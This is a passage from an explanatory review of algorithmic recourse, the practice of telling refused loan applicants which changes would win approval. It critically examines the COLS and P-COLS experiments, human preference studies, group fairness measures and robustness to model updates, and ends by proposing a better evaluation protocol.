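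Asking first is better when people differ mainly in which features they can't change, and when the form is short enough that a few tick boxes will do. The lender should ask which features an applicant can't change, but not why, since she shouldn't have to disclose an illness to say that she can't cut her spending. Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will answer truthfully, because a false answer would only get them worse advice. This assumption is reasonable as long as the lender doesn't use the answers to decide whether to lend.

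Alternating between showing options and collecting answers makes sense when there are many kinds of applicant and they can reply quickly, as on a website. With ten questions of two options each, a user sees at most 20 options but can give 1,024 sequences of answers, so the final advice can be much more specific than any list of 20. But each round also reveals more about the model. With its default settings, HARE shows up to 30 records that the model only just approves, which is usually more than enough to reconstruct a linear model with ten features.

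The last row of the table is an attractive compromise for a lender that writes letters. Suppose applicants choose "none of these" when their easiest option costs more than .6. Applicants 1 to 4 can start on A or B immediately, and only applicants 5 and 6 reply that neither suits them. A forced choice would have grouped these two with applicants 1 and 2, but the lender can identify them from the reply "none of these". The lender can print a short list of features beside that reply so that anyone who chooses it can also mark the ones she can't change.

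## What the experiments show

Most of the evidence that choosing options as a set helps people comes from one team's experiments with simulated users. The improvement is large and appears with several different models, but its meaning is less clear because the main measure of success reflects little of the effort users would have to make.

### What to measure

To test a method, a researcher gives each simulated user a real person's record and a hidden cost function. The method chooses a recourse set without access to that function, and the researcher then uses it to work out the user's minimum cost. Yadav and colleagues reported four main measures in 2021:

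- the share of users who are satisfied, meaning that their minimum cost is below a threshold, which was always 1
- the share of users with a usable option, meaning that their minimum cost is finite
- the average minimum cost
- validity, which is the number of distinct valid options in a set divided by the size of the set

In the loan example, a threshold of 1 is too high to separate good sets from poor ones. A costs less than 1 for all six applicants, so a letter that offers only A satisfies everybody. A letter with A, B and C also satisfies everybody, but its EMC is .217, compared with .617 for A alone. At a threshold of .3, A alone satisfies two applicants, and the three options together satisfy five. Yadav and colleagues argue that small changes in the threshold don't affect how methods rank, but they give results only for a threshold of 1.

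A repeated option lowers the validity measure as much as an invalid one does, so the shares of invalid options given earlier are upper limits.

### The main comparison

Yadav and colleagues used the census data (Adult) and Florida data (COMPAS) mentioned earlier. A small neural network predicted whether people in Adult earn more than $50,000 a year and whether defendants in COMPAS will reoffend within two years. The test users were 749 people from Adult and 491 from COMPAS who received unfavourable predictions.

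The experiments compared COLS and P-COLS with DiCE, two versions of FACE, random search, and Ustun and colleagues' Actionable Recourse. Each method had to produce ten options per user within the usual limit of 5,000 model runs.

| Method | Adult: satisfied | Adult: usable option | Adult: average cost | COMPAS: satisfied | COMPAS: usable option | COMPAS: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
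| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 1.37 | 0.4% | 0.4% | .54 |
| Random search | 6.3% | 31.8% | 1.40 | 30.0% | 39.2% | .77 |
| FACE, epsilon version | 15.2% | 22.6% | .76 | 12.2% | 12.2% | .29 |
| FACE, nearest-neighbour version | 25.3% | 35.0% | .74 | 12.2% | 12.2% | .29 |
| Actionable Recourse | 49.9% | 56.9% | .55 | 65.8% | 66.6% | .40 |
| COLS | 72.6% | 76.1% | .38 | 82.2% | 82.2% | .24 |
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 79.2% | .40 | 83.7% | 83.7% | .24 |

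Yadav and colleagues summarise this as satisfying up to 25.89 percentage points more users than strong rival methods. That figure is the gap between P-COLS and Actionable Recourse on Adult. In their discussion of the results, they wrongly attribute it to COMPAS and give the gap on Adult as 22.64 points, which is the Adult figure for COLS. The largest gap on COMPAS is 17.9 points.

Yadav and colleagues still give the main result as "up to 25.9% more users" in the abstract of their 2024 version. The increase is 25.9 percentage points, from 49.9% to 75.8%, which means about 52% more users.

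The advantage doesn't depend on one particular network. When Yadav and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, P-COLS led Actionable Recourse by 29.2 points on Adult and 22.1 on COMPAS. With logistic regression, a linear model of the kind Ustun and colleagues had in mind, P-COLS still led by 24.8 points on Adult and 14.9 on COMPAS.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With samples of 749 and 491 users, the margin of error on each share of satisfied users is about three percentage points either way, which could account for much of the difference between COLS and P-COLS.

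### Where the advantage comes from

Nearly all of P-COLS's advantage over Actionable Recourse comes from giving more people a usable option. On Adult, the share of users with a usable option was 22.4 points higher with P-COLS, so the size of finite costs accounts for only about 3.5 points of the 25.9-point advantage. On COMPAS, it accounts for 0.8 of the 17.9 points. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that P-COLS finds easier changes for people.

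Average cost can't fill this gap because it appears to leave out users with no usable option. A fairer comparison of effort would compare the two methods' costs for each user whom both methods helped.

The other measures help explain why some methods reached so few people. This table covers Adult, which has 12 features, and uses the reported sparsity to work out how many of them the average option changed:

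| Method | Features changed | Diversity (0 to 100) | Usable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, epsilon version | 3.0 | 4.8 | 22.6% |
| FACE, nearest-neighbour version | 3.4 | 8.6 | 35.0% |
| Actionable Recourse | 3.2 | 18.4 | 56.9% |
| COLS | 2.8 | 25.8 | 76.1% |
| DiCE | 6.3 | 3.9 | 8.3% |
| Random search | 7.2 | 48.3 | 31.8% |

The first four methods changed about three features per option. Among them, methods with more diverse sets gave more users an option they could use. Random search had the most diverse sets but gave far fewer users a usable option than COLS did, probably because each of its options changed about seven features.

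Yadav and colleagues conclude from the comparison that feature diversity may not be necessary to satisfy users. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because options that each change only a few features still need some variety in which features they change.

The table also shows that DiCE did not get a proper test. It is designed to produce diverse options, yet its sets were less diverse than those of any other method here. Yadav and colleagues also ran it on versions of the data in which categorical features could take more than two values. Its diversity on Adult then rose to 53.0, and it satisfied 6.3% of users on Adult and 14.9% on COMPAS. It still did far worse than COLS, but the 0.4% on COMPAS in the table is due more to the setup than to DiCE.

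As in the earlier comparison of rival goals, the test users' costs came from the same distribution that the EMC searches sampled. Yadav and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning, where training and test data come from the same source. But that source is usually the world, whereas here the researchers wrote the sampler themselves.

### What people preferred

Yadav and colleagues also ran a small study with human judges. Three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science each reviewed the same 100 simulated users from Adult. For each user, they saw the record, the preference scores, and the recourse from COLS and from Actionable Recourse, in random order and without the methods' names. They imagined being that user and said which recourse they would rather adopt.

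By majority vote, the assistants preferred COLS in 57% of cases and Actionable Recourse in 25%, with no preference in 18%. The 32-point difference has a margin of error of ±16 points. The assistants also judged 60% of the COLS recourses reasonable, compared with 33% for Actionable Recourse.

This is a useful check that the options the computer rates as good aren't absurd. It can't show what people would choose for themselves, because the assistants worked from preference scores that the sampler had generated. If a score showed that a user was happy to change her education, an assistant following the instructions would favour an option that changed it. COLS searched for options that suit users with scores of this kind, so it had a built-in advantage. The assistants agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of .74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that may only mean that they read the scores in the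 same way.

The study may not have tested sets, because Yadav and colleagues refer to "the recourse" from each method and don't explain whether the assistants saw one option or all ten. The abstract of the 2024 version doesn't mention the study.

The experiment by Tominaga and colleagues was closer to a real loan decision. They recruited people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, collected details of their work and education, and told them to wait two weeks for a review. Everyone then received a refusal and five options based on their own details. Participants rated each option on a seven-point scale for how reasonable it was as an explanation for the refusal and how willing they were to carry it out.

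As mentioned earlier, the size of a change did not correlate with how reasonable the option seemed. Willingness to act did depend on size: it was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant gave the top rating for reasonableness to an option that included going from ordinary employee to company president, because the difference in careers made the refusal understandable. Another found a tiny increase in teleworking hours an unconvincing reason for a refusal.

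To find out whether a set is useful, researchers should therefore ask people what they would do, not whether the advice seems reasonable. The same design could test sets directly by recording each participant's highest willingness to act among the options shown. Researchers could also follow Choudhury and colleagues, who measured each person's preferences before testing predictions about that person. In both studies, however, the loan was imaginary, and people often intend to do things they never start.

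### Results by group

A method can satisfy many users overall and still serve one group badly. Yadav and colleagues checked this on Adult by comparing the satisfied share of women with that of men, and of non-white users with that of white users:

| Method | Women | Men | Non-white users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable Recourse | 53.8% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| COLS | 72.7% | 72.3% | 67.6% | 73.6% |
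| P-COLS | 76.5% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The fairness measure is one group's share divided by the other's, so 1 means equal treatment. On gender, COLS and P-COLS are within 1% of equality, and Actionable Recourse is 12% away. The paper concludes that COLS and P-COLS are fairer in most comparisons.

Which method has the smaller racial disparity depends on the measure. The ratio of satisfied shares between white and non-white users is 1.07 for P-COLS and 1.10 for Actionable Recourse, which slightly favours P-COLS. But the gap between those shares is smaller for Actionable Recourse, at 4.7 percentage points against 5.1. Actionable Recourse also has the ratio closest to 1 for the share with a usable option (1.06, against 1.08 for COLS and 1.09 for P-COLS). With P-COLS, non-white users were 23% more likely than white users to be left unsatisfied, compared with 10% more likely with Actionable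 Recourse.

These differences are also uncertain. The published percentages fit a group of about 142 non-white users, so the 5-point gap for P-COLS could be off by about 8 points either way. The evidence is stronger that both groups did much better with P-COLS than with Actionable Recourse. The share of non-white users satisfied was 26 percentage points higher with P-COLS.

More importantly, the test could not detect unfairness caused by group differences in willingness to change features, which is the kind that matters most here. The sampler drew everyone's willingness from the same distribution, whatever their race or gender. If women had less time to work longer hours because they did more unpaid care, for example, the simulation would not reflect it. The results can show only whether differences in people's records led to unequal outcomes.

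In *Providing Fair Recourse over Plausible Groups*, Yetukuri, Hardy and colleagues compare how difficult and how feasible recourse is for groups that the model's data doesn't distinguish, such as married and single people. A lender can't see such differences in its own data, so it has to look for them in surveys.

The loan example shows how an average can hide them. Suppose that 90% of rejected applicants belong to a group in which cost functions 1 to 4 are equally likely, and 10% to a group in which 5 and 6 are:

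| Options offered | Overall EMC | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | .220 | .150 | .850 |
| A and D | .353 | .325 | .600 |
| B and C | .463 | .475 | .350 |
| A, B and C | .170 | .150 | .350 |

A and B are the best pair by overall EMC, but they leave the smaller group with an average cost of .850. A lender that chose the pair with the lowest cost for the worse-off group would pick B and C, but the larger group's cost would then be much higher. Comparing the groups separately suggests that adding C to A and B is better. This cuts the smaller group's cost by .5 and leaves the larger group's unchanged, although the overall EMC falls by only .05.

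In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2026), Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues argued for reporting the worst-off group's result alongside the gap between groups. The gap can shrink without helping anyone if the better-off group does worse.

They also argue that a fair test has to include the people the model approved. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of one group and 50% of another, and refused applicants in both have an average cost of .3. Recourse looks equal, but the average cost per applicant is .03 in the first group and .15 in the second. Their main measure, social burden, applies this idea to people who deserved approval in the first place:

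social burden = (share of qualified people refused) × (their average cost of recourse)

Barrainkua and colleagues reduced this burden by retraining the model to give more weight to qualified people who faced difficult recourse. On the Adult dataset, with race as the group and the recourse method of Wachter and colleagues, the worst-off group's burden fell from 1.28 to 0.79. The measured gap between groups rose from 0.01 to 0.16, so anyone looking only at the gap would have concluded that the retraining made things worse, even though it helped every group. A correct decision is better for someone the lender wrongly refused than even an excellent recourse set.

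The number of options a group receives doesn't show how hard those options are to carry out. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) aim, among other goals, to give each group a similar number of valid options. A group whose members have no free time could receive four options that all take time, and by this measure the group would still count as well served.

### When the model changes

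Yadav and colleagues generated new options for each retrained network, so these tests don't show whether an option still works after the lender replaces its model.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, provides the most relevant recent evidence. Predictive multiplicity means that several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. In one test, Jabbari trained 12 decision trees on German credit data and looked for changes within a fixed budget, which limited how far a person's record could move:

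| Budget | One change that all 12 trees accept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% of people |
| 3 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 100% |

At a budget of 2, 94.5% of people had an acceptable change for every tree if the change could differ from tree to tree. Jabbari tested single changes, not sets, but these figures limit how well a set could do. With 12 options, one for each tree, 94.5% of people would have a valid option whichever tree the lender used. With three or four options, the share would be between 53.4% and 94.5%.

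The potential gain is much smaller for some models. With 24 linear models on the same data and the same budget, 57.2% of people had a single change that every model accepted, and 64.4% had an acceptable change for each model when the changes could differ. Even a list of 24 options could therefore raise the share of people served by only about seven percentage points.

Several options protect an applicant only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of A, B and C has a 20% chance of failing when the lender updates its model. All three fail less than 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they share a single cause. Raising the approval cut-off is one such cause, because options that only just passed the old cut-off will all miss the new one.

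A partial failure can also do a lot of harm. If the new model gives less weight to debt, B may fail while A and C still work. Everyone still has a valid option, but the EMC rises from .217 to .450, entirely because of higher costs for applicants 3 and 4. After a model change, an evaluation should therefore recalculate the minimum cost as well as check that something in the set is still valid.

Timing also limits how well a set protects against model changes. An applicant usually knows something about her own costs when she chooses, but she can't know which model the lender will use in a year. If she has spent that year on the qualification and the new model no longer rewards it, it may be too late to use the other options in the letter. A set therefore works better for unknown costs than for unknown models. The lender should deal with model changes by making each option robust to them or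 promising to honour it for a fixed period.

A safety margin can help a great deal. In another experiment, Jabbari looked for changes that 12 neural networks would all accept, then tested them on 50 new networks. With COMPAS data and a budget of 3, the smallest such changes worked for 92% of people on the original networks, but nobody had a change that all 50 new networks accepted. Changes that raised the lowest of the 12 scores as far as the budget allowed worked for 92% on the original networks and 90% on the new ones.

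This is a demanding test, since a real applicant faces one new model, not 50. The result is still a concern for any method that minimises cost, including COLS, because the lowest-cost options tend to only just pass. Margins don't always work either. On the German data, the same approach satisfied all 50 new networks for only 14% of people.

Model changes can also affect groups unequally. Jabbari tested this with 12 trees trained on the Give Me Some Credit data and a budget of 1. When people had to satisfy one tree at a time, the success rate for those under 40 was 6.7 points lower than for older people. The gap was 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy every tree.

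### Testing a set-based method

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the 2021 comparison, or a field trial in which a lender sent recourse sets to real applicants and recorded what they did. Researchers have mostly tested later methods, including PEAR and HARE, on simulated users too.

A replication would be cheap, because the code is public. A more informative test would also change how they scored the results:

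1. Give every method the same users, number of options and budget of model runs. Then let each selection rule choose from one shared candidate pool, so that a better search doesn't look like a better objective. Include the best single option as a baseline.
2. Give invalid options an infinite cost before calculating anyone's minimum cost.
3. Take the test users' costs from a different source than the costs used in the search. Answers from real people are best, and a very different family of simulated costs is the minimum.
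4. Report the share of users with a usable option, the satisfied share at several thresholds (such as .1, .3 and .5), and the average cost for users whom all the methods helped. Add the result for the whole pool to show how much better any set could have done.
5. Report each measure by group, with the number of people in the group and a margin of error, and state the result for the worst-off group. Include how often the model refuses each group and how often it does so wrongly.
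6. Run last year's options through this year's model, or through a few dozen retrained ones. Record how often the option a user would have chosen still works, how often any option does, and what the minimum cost has become.
7. Randomly assign real applicants to receive one option, several options chosen for diversity, or several chosen by EMC. Record who starts on an option, who finishes, and who gets approved.

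Only the last step measures whether recourse achieves its purpose, and it needs a fairly large lender. If 20% of applicants act on a single option, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 1,100 people in each group, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The lender would also have to follow applicants long enough for them to finish a qualification.
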